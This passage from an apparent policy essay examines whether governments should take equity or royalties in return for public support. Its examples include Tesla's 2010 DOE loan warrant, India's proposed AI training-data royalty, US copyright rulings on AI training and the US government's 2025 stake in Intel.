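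The full warrant is worth the share price minus $7.54, multiplied by 3,090,111 shares. In May 2013 Tesla sold new stock at $92.24, which gives $84.70 × 3,090,111, or about $262 million. Tesla split its stock five for one in 2020 and three for one in 2022, so each share in the original warrant would have become 15 shares, each with a purchase price of about 50 cents.

| Date | Share price, before the splits | Value of the full warrant |
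|---|---|---|
| May 2013, when Tesla repaid | $92 | $262 million |
| End of 2013 | $150 | $442 million |
| December 2018, when the first portion was due | $366 | $1.1 billion |
| December 15, 2023, the last day to buy | $3,803 | $11.7 billion |

These maximum values assume that Tesla kept to its original repayment schedule and that the department waited. By 2023 the full warrant would have covered roughly 46 million shares, about 1.5 percent of the 3.16 billion shares reported in Tesla's *Annual Report on Form 10-K for the Year Ended December 31, 2022* (2023).

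### Why early repayment cancelled them

If Tesla owed nothing in December 2018, no shares would become available, so Tesla could cancel the warrant by repaying the loan before then. Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2013) shows that the warrant was effectively cancelled even before Tesla repaid the loan. In March 2013, Tesla and the department moved the final payment from 2022 to December 2017, a year before the first shares would have become available. Tesla had valued the warrant at $10.7 million at the end of 2012, but valued it at zero by the end of March. In exchange, the government got a promise of faster repayment.

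Tesla then raised about $1.07 billion from investors in May. It used $451.8 million to pay off the loan, including a $10.8 million penalty for paying early.

Tesla gave up a very cheap loan by repaying early. The department charged interest at about the Treasury's own borrowing rate, between 1.7 and 3.4 percent on the money Tesla drew in 2010. Tesla estimated at the end of 2012 that the $452.3 million it owed had a market value of only $366.9 million, because a private lender would have wanted a much higher rate. The difference of about $85 million roughly measures the subsidy left in the loan at that point. The warrant can't explain why Tesla paid a penalty to repay the loan in May, because Tesla had in effect escaped the warrant in March. More likely, Tesla wanted to end the loan contract's limits on what it could do, including how much it could borrow elsewhere. The warrant better explains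 the March agreement to repay on a faster schedule. Tesla gave up several years of cheap credit, but it spared its shareholders a claim that would have been worth up to $262 million by May.

The better Tesla did, the more the warrant could cost its shareholders, and the more easily Tesla could raise the money to cancel it. Unlike a venture capitalist, who gains most when a company does very well, the government could profit from the warrant only if Tesla's stock stayed above $7.54 but the company could not refinance its $465 million loan within nine years.

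When Tesla's accountants first valued the warrant, they simulated many possible paths for the share price and assumed that on each path Tesla would do whichever was cheaper, repay the loan early or leave the warrant in place. The average value was $6.3 million. In November 2010 Panasonic paid $21.15 a share for Tesla stock, a price at which the full warrant would have been worth $42 million if the Department of Energy could have exercised it immediately. Tesla still valued it at $6.1 million at the end of that year.

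The warrant therefore worked well as a penalty for slow repayment but very badly as an investment. Not all warrants have this flaw. When the government guaranteed loans to the carmaker Chrysler in 1980, it took warrants on 14.4 million shares, and these warrants did not depend on the loan balance. Chrysler repaid the loans in 1983, seven years early, but still had to buy back the warrants for $311 million.

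In 2013 the journalist Scott Woolley argued in Slate that the government had lost more by not insisting on Tesla stock than it had lost on Solyndra. Grist called this "a goofy argument". Judged by the warrant the government actually had, Woolley was wrong at the time, because the warrant was worth at most $262 million, about half of the Solyndra loss. Ten years later the same warrant would have been worth more than 20 times that loss. But few governments would have held one volatile stock for a decade, and nobody could have known in 2010 that Tesla's would rise so much.

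The loan also gave the department a good deal of control without any shares. The contract restricted Tesla's ability to pay dividends, merge with another company or enter a new line of business. Tesla would also be in default if Elon Musk and his affiliates sold more than 35 percent of their stock before a set date. A lender to an AI company could use similar clauses to require safety tests, but the company could escape them by repaying the loan, as Tesla did.

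### The record of the whole programme

The Department of Energy's loan programmes had paid out $49.0 billion by September 2025, according to its *Portfolio*. Borrowers had repaid $17.3 billion of that and paid $6.2 billion in interest, while actual and expected losses came to $1.03 billion. Solyndra accounts for about half of those losses, and judging the programmes by that loan alone makes them look far more wasteful than they have been.

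The official loss rate of 2.1 percent is a little too low because it is a share of all the money paid out, most of which borrowers still owe. Losses are about 5.6 percent of the $18.3 billion that has been either repaid or lost. This figure is probably too high, since the losses include estimates for loans that are still outstanding.

The $6.2 billion in interest isn't profit either, because it doesn't subtract what the Treasury paid to borrow the money. On loans like Tesla's, that would have used up nearly all of the interest, so taxpayers cover the defaults. In its *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), the Department of Energy expected to lend about $5.25 billion to vehicle manufacturers that year, at an eventual cost to the public of $287 million, or 5.5 percent.

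A stake in Tesla could have paid for all of this, but Tesla was an unusual borrower. Ford received $5.9 billion from the vehicle programme, more than 12 times as much as Tesla, and much of the department's other lending went to power plants with fixed contracts to sell their electricity. Warrants on companies like these would have earned modest sums at best. The case for attaching warrants to public loans therefore depends on very few borrowers, and those borrowers are also the most likely to find money elsewhere.

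### Does public venture capital work?

Some governments not only lend to young companies but also invest in them directly, or subsidise private funds that do. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compared companies in many countries by who had financed them. Companies with both government-sponsored and private venture capital raised more money than those with private backing alone, and much more than those with government backing alone. They were also more likely to reach a successful exit, in which investors can sell their shares through a stock market listing or a takeover. Countries with more government venture capital had more venture funding per company, so the public money seems mostly to have added to private investment rather than replaced it.

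The details are less encouraging for a stake in a frontier developer. An earlier version of the study, *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010), found that companies did better than privately funded ones if they got a moderate share of their money from government-sponsored funds, but worse if they got a large share. The benefit appeared only with funds that governments supported but did not own outright. The poor results came largely from investments made when private venture capital was plentiful, as it is for AI in 2026.

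Canada's experience was worse. *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008) found signs that government-backed funds in Canada had crowded out private investors and helped their companies less than private funds did. All of these studies measure how the companies fared, but a fund can back companies that do well and still earn little for the public if it pays too much for its stakes or sells them too early.

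### What the public gives to AI computing

AI companies need vast amounts of chips, buildings and electricity, and governments support all three. The largest visible form of support is state sales tax exemptions for servers and other data centre equipment. The National Conference of State Legislatures counts 38 states with dedicated incentives for data centres, News From The States reported. The exemptions cost Virginia $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, about 16 times the state's initial annual projections, and cost Texas more than $1 billion against an estimate of $130 million, Bloomberg Government reported. Georgia raised its forecast of the cost for fiscal 2026 by 664 percent in eight months, to $2.5 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DATA SURGE* (2026). The watchdog Good Jobs First estimates that Georgia's cities and counties will lose another $1.1 billion in 2026, according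 to a summary by AutoInformed.

The national total is unknown because 14 states do not report their losses. Virginia reports a total but does not disclose which companies benefit, according to The Center Square's *Virginia Data Center Deals Lack Transparency, Watchdog Says* (2025).

Any company that is big enough can get these exemptions. In Illinois, a data centre and its tenants must together invest at least $250 million over five years and create at least 20 jobs (Venable, *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs*, 2026). The exemption goes to the owner of the building or the servers, often a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so they benefit only to the extent that the savings lower their rent.

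The National Taxpayers Union objects to calling any of this a subsidy. Sales tax is meant to fall on consumers, and states normally exempt business equipment to avoid taxing the same product twice, once when a company buys its machines and again when it sells what they make. The principle is sound, and if states applied it to every business, the public would have no special favour to be repaid for. But many states tax the computers an ordinary office buys, and a small company cannot meet a $250 million threshold.

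Local governments also make individual deals on property tax. Amazon's tax breaks around the small city of Boardman, Oregon, have been worth more than $435 million, according to Stateline's *Several States Didn’t Report Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks, Study Says* (2026).

Federal tax rules let companies in every industry deduct the full cost of equipment and research immediately. In 2025 Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that restoring these rules would cost about $363 billion for equipment and $141 billion for research over ten years. Each buyer benefits from the timing of the deduction. A profitable company that buys $1 billion of AI chips saves $210 million in tax in the first year, instead of spreading that saving over six tax years. At a discount rate of 7 percent, having the money early is worth about $23 million. State sales tax exemptions are less well known but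 worth more to the buyer, since a state that waives a 6 percent tax on the same chips gives up $60 million. A developer with large losses gets even less from the federal rule, because it has little tax to save.

Federal support for land and power goes to particular sites and companies. In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for private data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. Each site's value to a developer will depend on the lease. The department also lends to utilities, which need new power plants and lines partly because of data centres. In 2026 it announced loans of $5.1 billion to Alliant Energy and up to $3.26 billion to AEP Texas, according to the department's *Learn more about Loans*. In November 2025 it lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania whose output Microsoft had agreed to buy.

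The Department of Energy's loan office still has more than $250 billion in available lending authority, according to the department's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026). But borrowers face political risk. In January 2026, the department said in *Energy Department Reins in Over $83 Billion in Biden-Era Loans* (2026) that it was restructuring, revising or eliminating over $83 billion of the $104 billion in loans and commitments it had inherited from the Biden administration.

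Public research computing is much smaller, and hardly any of it goes to frontier developers. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give university researchers access to computers and data. The National Science Foundation began a far smaller pilot in 2024, and researchers apply for computing time on it. Companies including Nvidia and Microsoft donated some of the computing, so part of the support goes from the industry to the public.

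Government contracts do go directly to the developers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A contract at a fair price is a purchase, so these awards count as public support only to the extent that the government overpays or takes a risk that other customers would not.

### Which of these could carry a stake

A warrant needs a contract, and someone on the other side who wants the deal enough to sign it.

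| Support | Who receives it | Open to all or bargained | Could it carry a stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal write-offs | Any company with taxable profits | Open | No, there is no contract |
| State sales-tax exemptions | Owners and tenants of large data centres | Open above a threshold | Only if the state requires an agreement |
| Local property-tax deals | The owner of the site | Often bargained | Yes, usually in the owner |
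| Loans for power | Mostly utilities | Bargained | Yes, but in the utility |
| Federal land | The developer of the site | Bargained | Yes |
| Research computing | Mostly universities | By application | A royalty suits it better |
| Government contracts | Frontier developers and others | Bargained | Yes |

Congress could tax companies in stock, but that would be a new tax, not a condition of an existing tax break. Virginia, by contrast, already makes data centre operators sign an agreement before they get its tax exemption, and could add terms to that agreement. A state that asked for shares would risk losing the project to another state that offers an exemption. A state can more easily reduce its exemption, and by March 2026 more than a dozen were cutting back or rewriting theirs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026).

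Federal land and loans are better suited to a stake. Investing in AI's *Should The Government Take Stakes In Frontier Labs?* describes a plan under discussion in 2026 in which AI companies would trade shares for federal land, faster energy permits, access to the grid and security clearances. The government can reasonably sell or lease land for shares. But officials are supposed to grant permits and clearances on the merits, and a company that could pay for one in stock would in effect be buying a regulatory decision.

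Even a well-written warrant would probably cover only a small share of these companies. Tesla's warrant covered $23.3 million of stock at the purchase price, or 5 percent of the loan. On the same terms, a $5 billion loan to Anthropic would give the government warrants on $250 million of stock, about 0.014 percent of the company at its first-day value. The government would have to lend Anthropic about $1.75 trillion, its entire first-day value, to get warrants on 5 percent of the company.

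A large customer can ask for much more than that. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million of its shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI receives them in stages as it buys AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. AMD agreed because it badly wanted the order. The government could seek similar terms from an AI company if its order mattered as much, but a $200 million order is far too small to matter that much to a company worth over a trillion dollars. The government got a large stake in Intel by turning chip factory grants into shares, but Intel was in a much weaker position.

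One idea from 2026 is to charge royalties on discoveries made with public computing and spend the proceeds on more of it. Researchers already have to accept conditions when they apply to use public computing, so a royalty could be one of them. But it is hard to work out how much of a discovery is due to the computer. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose markets and institutions that would, among other things, assign credit among the scientists and AI agents who contribute to a result, in the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They also expect physical testing to become the main bottleneck as AI makes new hypotheses almost effortless to generate. If so, laboratories and clinical trials will deserve more of the credit for most discoveries than computers will.

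A royalty on discoveries made on public computers would raise modest sums. Lutnick's plan to take half of universities' patent revenue would cost them an estimated $1.8 billion, which implies total revenue of about $3.6 billion. If a tenth of that came from discoveries made on public computers, a 5 percent royalty would raise $18 million a year. By comparison, Frontier, the supercomputer that the Department of Energy opened at Oak Ridge in 2022, cost about $600 million.

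## India's proposed royalty on AI training data

A government that wants a stake can write it into the terms of a grant or loan, but most of the people whose writing and images trained today's AI models never signed a contract with a developer. In December 2025, a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) proposed a law that would let developers train on any lawfully obtained copyrighted work without asking the owner, but require them to pay a share of their revenue in return. The plan is set out in DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), and India has not adopted it. The European think tank Open Future, in *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”*, called the plan probably the most comprehensive government attempt to require payment for the use of copyrighted works in AI.

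### Who would pay, and on what

Technology companies mostly asked the committee for a copyright exemption for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. The European Union has such an exemption and lets owners opt out of it. The committee objected that small creators often don't know how to opt out and can't check whether developers have complied. The creative industries wanted voluntary licences, but the committee thought negotiating with so many owners would take too long, especially for start-ups. Under its compromise, owners would have to be paid but could not refuse to let developers use their works. Developers would still not be allowed to bypass paywalls.

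Any company would owe the royalty once it earned revenue from a model trained on copyrighted works. If it sold the model, the buyer would take over the obligation. The royalty would also cover models already on the market, so that new companies would not have to compete with older ones that had used the works for free.

The committee based the royalty on gross worldwide revenue from the model. India's IT ministry, which supported the plan, wanted to exempt companies below a minimum revenue. Most members refused, reasoning that a small company would owe little anyway.

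The committee did not propose a rate. The government would appoint a second committee to set one and review it every three years, and anyone affected could challenge the rate in court. The second committee's members would be officials and legal, economic and technical experts, with one representative of developers and one of the body that collects the royalties. As a precedent, DPIIT cited a compulsory licence under which Indian FM radio stations had to pay music owners 2 percent of their advertising revenue.

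### Who would receive the money

Developers would pay a new non-profit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. Each developer would declare how much of its training data was text, music, film and so on, and the collective would divide the money in those proportions. A society for each kind of work would then pay the owners who had registered their works with it. Each society could pay the same amount for every work or more for valuable ones. In one illustration, 60 percent of the money goes to high-value works, 30 percent to medium-value works and 10 percent to the rest.

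Some kinds of work have no such society in India. The collective would hold their share for three years, and if nobody had formed a society by then, it would move the money into a welfare fund for things like shared studios, equipment and training.

If the rate were 1 percent, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would pay $100 million a year. With 100 million registered works, each would earn $1 a year before administrative costs. A novelist with five registered books would get $5, while a photographer with 20,000 registered pictures would get $20,000. Equal payment per work therefore rewards quantity, and AI has made it very easy to produce many works. The societies would have to exclude fakes and anything made after the model was trained, which could easily cost more than $1 per work.

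Paying by value helps a few people. If 1 million of the works rank as high-value, 9 million as medium and 90 million as low, each high-value work would earn $60 a year, each medium one $3.33 and each low one 11 cents. Even a novelist with five high-value books would get only $300 a year.

The same $100 million in a common fund could pay for 2,000 grants of $50,000 each. The fund would not need to trace the owners of 100 million works, but someone would have to choose the recipients, and most people whose work trained the model would get nothing directly. An equal dividend to India's 1.4 billion people would come to about 7 cents each. At this scale the money can support shared projects but can't provide anyone with an income.

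A common fund may also fail to spend what it collects. Reddy (2026), in *Takshashila Policy Advisory*, cited columnist Meghna Bal's example of an Indian labour welfare fund whose 52 billion rupees (roughly $600 million) had not reached workers. Reddy, who works at an Indian think tank, also expects established artists and intermediaries to get most of the AI royalties.

### The industry's dissent and the government's delay

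Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main association, had members on the committee and formally dissented. It called the compulsory fee a "tax or levy on innovation" and asked for a data-mining exemption with an opt-out. Sharma (2025) reported in *Nasscom pushes back against DPIIT plan* that, two days after publication, Nasscom and several large technology companies were calling the plan difficult or impossible to carry out.

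The most serious legal objection is that India's copyright law applies only in India. A developer that copies and trains on Indian works abroad therefore does not infringe it, according to the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*. The developer could then sell the finished model in India without owing the royalty. Parliament could close this gap by charging every company that sells AI in India, regardless of where it trains. But the charge would then effectively be a sales tax, and Indian sales would be a more natural base for it than worldwide revenue.

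Reddy argued that a charge on worldwide revenue would also drive Indian start-ups abroad, and that foreign developers might leave India, just as platforms dropped news when Canada told them to pay publishers for links. The Canadian example is less discouraging than Reddy suggested, because although Meta blocked news there, Google agreed to pay publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year.

The government has moved slowly since. A senior official expected it to change the copyright law within three years, according to *Copyright Act likely to be amended to address AI issues* (2025). The committee had promised a second paper, on the ownership of what AI produces, by February 2026. It had not prepared one by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The IT ministry has meanwhile worked on making data easier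 to use. At the end of October it launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026).

A court ruling has also weakened the plan's legal premise. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024 for training on its articles, and in July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused to order OpenAI to stop while the case continues. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) described this as the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. Bansal found provisionally that OpenAI's training was "fair dealing", one of the uses Indian law permits without a licence. According to Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, Bansal also thought that needing licences from many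 sources would make developing a model "economically unviable".

The second argument doesn't count against DPIIT's plan, because the plan replaces many licences with one, but the first does. If developers may already train for free, the royalty is a new charge on something lawful, and Parliament would need a reason for it other than infringement. ANI has appealed, and the court listed the case for December 5, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

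### The American route through the courts

The United States has no compulsory licence for AI training, so copyright owners have to sue. Developers defend themselves by claiming fair use, which judges assess by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. Federal trial courts issued three important rulings on this defence in 2025.

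In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' case summaries to build a competing legal search tool. The tool did not generate text, so the ruling is less relevant to language models than the two June rulings that followed.

Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was "exceedingly transformative" and fair use, and that the company could scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to keep in a permanent library, which Alsup held was not fair use. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, mainly because they had brought too little evidence. Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be illegal, because a flood of AI-written books could shrink the market for human ones. The two judges disagreed sharply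 on this point, which higher courts will have to settle.

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated copies. The settlement covers about 480,000 books, or roughly $3,000 a book before legal fees. Authors often share that payment with their publishers. Owners who had not registered their copyright in time got nothing.

An owner in the earlier Indian example would need 3,000 years to collect $3,000. Paying that much for each of 100 million works would cost $300 billion. But the $3,000 is compensation for piracy, under a law that allows damages of up to $150,000 a work, so it is a poor guide to a book's value as training data. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have bought one copy of each book, scanned it and owed nothing more. At $20 a copy, seven million books would have cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement.

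### Whose data it is

None of the settlement money goes to the public, because copyrighted works belong to particular people and companies. If the US government took shares in Anthropic on the grounds that Claude had learned from novels, the novelists could reasonably ask why they didn't get the shares. Copyright supports paying authors, perhaps through a collective like India's, but it gives the Treasury no claim of its own.

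People usually own the copyright in their social media posts, but they accept terms that let the network use the posts and often license them to others. Reddit sells Google access to its users' posts, reportedly for about $60 million a year, and the users receive nothing under the contract. European privacy law lets people object to some uses of their personal data but does not entitle them to a fee. Collective payment makes sense because a single post is worth almost nothing and no user can bargain alone. But the people with a claim are Reddit's users, who live in many countries, rather than the citizens of any one country.

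Taxpayers paid for government data such as weather records, patents and census tables. But US law gives the federal government no copyright in its own works within the United States, and agencies publish them for anyone to use, including for profit. A government has a much stronger bargaining position with records it still controls. Several English hospital trusts gave Sensyne Health, an AI company, access to anonymised patient records in return for shares. The company nearly ran out of money in 2022, and the shares lost almost all their value. A public body that can refuse access to its data can therefore trade that access for equity, but it may choose the wrong company.

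Nobody owns public-domain text, such as the novels of Dickens. Copyright expires so that later authors, publishers and film-makers can build on old work for free, and a developer that trains on Dickens is doing much the same. A government can still charge for the use of a common resource. In 1958 Argentina introduced a fee for commercial uses of public-domain works, with the money going to a national arts fund. DPIIT cited an Indian law that requires companies using the country's biological resources to pay a percentage of their sales. Both charges apply to a whole class of users, so a charge on AI developers alone would need some further reason, such as the size of their profits.

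### From supplying data to owning shares

Some American proposals seek public ownership rather than payment. The Sanders bill includes a finding that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, and Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz proposed their stock tax partly to compensate the public for its data.

Suppliers are normally paid in money, not shares. A paper mill doesn't own part of the newspapers printed on its paper. Some suppliers do bargain for equity, as Stanford did when it licensed PageRank to Google, but Stanford owned the patent and could have refused to license it. Advocates of a public stake reply that developers never gave the public a chance to bargain, and that a company shouldn't gain by taking first and negotiating later. This is a good argument for damages where the company needed permission, but it is much weaker for material the company was free to use, such as Dickens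 or a weather record.

Even a valid claim to payment does not establish a claim to shareholder voting rights, or to the part of a company's value that comes from its engineers and chips. A developer short of cash might prefer to pay the debt in shares, but it would owe the same amount.

One objection to comparing training data with Alaska's oil is that a model can train on a book without using it up, while Alaska loses each barrel that a company pumps. DPIIT replies that AI-generated work can draw readers and viewers away from the originals, so fewer people will be able to afford to create new ones. That is the usual reason for copyright, which has always let creators charge for works that many people can use at once. But it justifies paying only people who are still creating, and only enough to keep them creating. A report for the European Parliament, which DPIIT quoted, recommended setting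 the royalty at the lowest rate that would do this. That rate could be far below the value that the data added to the model.

Another difficulty is that removing any one person's writing from the training data would leave the model practically unchanged. If contributors were paid only for the value that would be lost without them individually, each would get almost nothing, even though the model could not exist without all of them. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way around this problem in 1953. His method adds contributors one at a time, credits each with the value that appears when they join, and averages that credit over all possible orders.

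A model might need one developer and any 90 of 100 available works, and be worth $101 (chosen to give round numbers). If the developer and the works arrive in random order, the developer is equally likely to have any number of works from 0 to 100 ahead of it. Its arrival creates the model only if at least 90 works are already there, which happens in 11 of the 101 cases. The developer is therefore credited with $11, and the works share the other $90, or 90 cents each. If the model needs only 10 of the 100 works, the developer gets $91 and each work gets 10 cents.

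Contributors can have a large collective claim even if each one's data has a tiny effect, and the size of that claim depends on how replaceable the data are. DPIIT rejected the Shapley method for setting royalties because it might not capture the complex interactions inside a neural network, and chose a flat percentage. A flat percentage works almost as well for a common fund, which needs only a total, but nobody knows how to measure that total. Replaceability also weakens a single country's claim, because a developer that lost all the text from one mid-sized country could probably replace most of it.

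Contributors also live all over the world, while a national fund pays only its own citizens. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, and even allowing for how much of the internet they wrote, a fund that paid only them would keep money owed to others. Each country could instead collect for itself, but if 100 countries used India's base and each took 1 percent of a developer's worldwide revenue, the developer would have none left. Charging only on local sales would avoid this, but rich countries that buy a lot of AI would then collect the most, regardless of who wrote the training data. Supporters of a national fund can fairly answer that countries tax the companies within their reach and rarely share the proceeds with foreigners. That justifies a tax, though, which a government can levy whether or not its citizens supplied any data.

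Finally, developers now buy or generate much of their training data. DPIIT lists licences that OpenAI has signed with the Associated Press, News Corp, Le Monde and others. Those publishers have already agreed a price, so the public can hardly charge for the same articles again. Developers also train models on text generated by other models, and on problems whose answers a computer can check. Advocates reply, correctly, that the models producing this material were first trained on human writing, but that writing presumably contributes less to each new generation of models.

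DPIIT's plan partly accounts for this by reducing the royalty in proportion to the proprietary share of the developer's training data. If 60 percent of the data were proprietary, the $100 million in the earlier example would fall to $40 million. The government would have to decide whether model-written text counts as proprietary, and developers would have a strong incentive to say it does. A royalty can at least be adjusted each year as the mix of training data changes. Shares granted once would give the public the same fraction of the company even if its later models used hardly any public data.

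## The US government's stake in Intel and its other shareholdings

In August 2025 the US government agreed to become the largest shareholder in Intel, the only American company that makes advanced computer chips in its own factories. Unlike India, which has no contract with the AI developers it hopes to charge, the US government already had a contract with Intel. The Commerce Department had promised the company up to $7.865 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. The Trump administration converted the grants it had not yet paid into shares, along with some money from a related Pentagon programme.

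Intel was in a weak position to refuse. It had lost $18.8 billion in 2024, suspended its dividend and repeatedly delayed a large factory in Ohio.

### The terms

The agreement covers $8.87 billion, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025). Of this, $5.695 billion was the unpaid part of the CHIPS Act grants, and the other $3.175 billion was due under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Pentagon. In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433,323,000 new shares at an average of $20.47 each. When the deal closed on August 27, Intel received the $5.695 billion and issued 274.6 million shares to the Commerce Department. It put the remaining 158.7 million in escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave money arrives.

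The government's stake in Intel, usually described as 9.9 percent, was 9.0 percent of the company after the new shares were issued, or 433.3 million of 4.81 billion shares. The 433.3 million shares are exactly 9.9 percent of the 4.377 billion that Intel had before it issued them. A 9.9 percent stake in the enlarged company would have required about 481 million new shares, and the additional 48 million would have been worth $3 billion in December 2026. Intel has since sold shares to Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, which reduced the government's stake to about 8.5 percent.

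The escrow has an odd feature. If the Secure Enclave payments never come, for whatever reason, the government still gets half of the remaining shares for nothing, and Intel cancels the other half. For every two shares in escrow, then, the government can pay $40 and receive both or pay nothing and receive one. Paying is the better deal only if a share is worth more than $40. On the day of the agreement a share was worth about $25, so in purely financial terms the government stood to gain by not paying. (It would also have gone without the chips, so it had other reasons to pay.)

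The stake comes with very few control rights. The government has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it must vote for the board's nominees and proposals. It may vote as it likes only on matters that affect the agreement or that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. The second exception could cover a lot, since the government decides how good the relationship is. On ordinary matters, the promise to vote with the board strengthens Intel's management against other shareholders, as Intel acknowledged in its list of risks. The promise may not last, because the department can amend the agreement on its own to comply with a future federal law.

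The warrant gives the government more influence than its votes do. It lets the government buy another 240.5 million shares, 5 percent of the enlarged company, at $20 each if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, the factories that make chips for Intel and other companies. At a share price of $63, exercising the warrant would bring the government a profit of about $10.4 billion at the other shareholders' expense. This penalizes Intel for selling control of the factories, and the penalty grows as its stock rises. Tesla could avoid its warrant by repaying a loan early, but Intel can avoid this one only by keeping its majority stake in the foundry business until the warrant expires in August 2030.

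The government also gave up some of its grant conditions, which Intel listed in its second filing on the deal, the *Form 8-K* (2025) of late August. Intel no longer had to reach construction milestones before it was paid, follow workforce policies beyond what the law requires, or share the cash its projects earned above certain thresholds. The cash-sharing condition was already a fairly sensible form of recoupment, tied to the factories that the public was paying for. The department kept the limits on expanding in certain foreign countries and on spending the money on dividends or share buybacks.

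### How the board came to agree

On August 7, 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over business ties to China. Tan went to the White House four days later, and the administration then demanded shares in the company. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, described court documents about the demand, which WIRED first reported. According to Intel's notes of a call, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday.

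Shapiro accepted that the board could say no, but added that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. He also suggested that the administration's goodwill could help Intel, for instance in its dealings with customers. According to the board minutes, the directors did not find the economic terms attractive as they stood. They approved the deal two days later.

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, has sued the directors and the department, alleging that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A federal judge in Delaware is due to hear the company's motion to dismiss on December 10, 2026. The notes are one side's record of a conversation, and Intel's account may be right about the details. But a board free to refuse an offer it had found unattractive would not normally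 approve it within days.

### What the stake has earned

Intel's shares closed at $63.06 on December 3, 2026, according to International Business Times' *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (2026). At that price, the government's full 433.3 million shares were worth $27.3 billion, which is $18.5 billion more than the $8.87 billion in grants. About $11.6 billion of that gain is on the shares the government received at the start. By midday the next day, the value of the full holding had fallen by $1.5 billion. These figures assume that the government has sold nothing and will receive every share in escrow.

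Intel's stock closed at $24.80 on the day of the deal, so $4.33 of the gain per share came from the discount. Comparing Intel with other chip companies helps show how much of the rest came from the stake itself. The PHLX Semiconductor index, which tracks 30 chip companies, stood at 9,626.80 on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). In the year to August 12, 2026, it never fell below 5,480.05, according to Google Finance's *PHLX Semiconductor Sector*. The index has therefore risen by at most 76 percent since the deal, compared with 154 percent for Intel.

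| Part of the gain | Per share | On 433.3 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| Discount on the day of the deal | $4.33 | $1.9 billion |
| Rise in line with chip stocks | up to $18.77 | up to $8.1 billion |
| Intel's rise beyond that | at least $19.49 | at least $8.4 billion |
| Total | $42.59 | $18.5 billion |

The discount was a transfer from Intel's other shareholders, and the stake did not cause the rise in chip stocks. The third row includes any effect the stake had on Intel's value, along with everything else that has happened to the company since, such as the 78 percent rise in data centre revenue in its latest reported quarter.

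The clearest evidence is the market's first reaction. Fortune (2025) reported that Intel's stock rose 5.5 percent on the day of the announcement, a gain of about $560 million on the government's shares. News of the talks had already been moving the price for a week, so the full effect was probably larger.

Nvidia's investment in Intel is hard to interpret. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion, which sent Intel's stock up by more than a fifth. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had no part in the deal. That may be true, but Nvidia badly needed export licences from the same administration, and nobody outside the two companies can tell how much that influenced its decision. SoftBank had announced a $2 billion investment four days before the government's deal, which suggests that Intel could raise some private money without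 government help.

How much the government paid for its Intel shares is also debatable. Trump says it paid nothing. If the government would have handed over the $8.87 billion anyway, he is right, and the whole $27.3 billion is a gain. But then Intel's other shareholders gave up 433 million shares for nothing, which is Paisner's complaint. If the government could lawfully have kept the money, it did pay for the shares, and Intel got something real in return. The truth is probably in between, because Intel still had to meet milestones under the old contract and might have missed some.

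### Minerals, steel and chip exports

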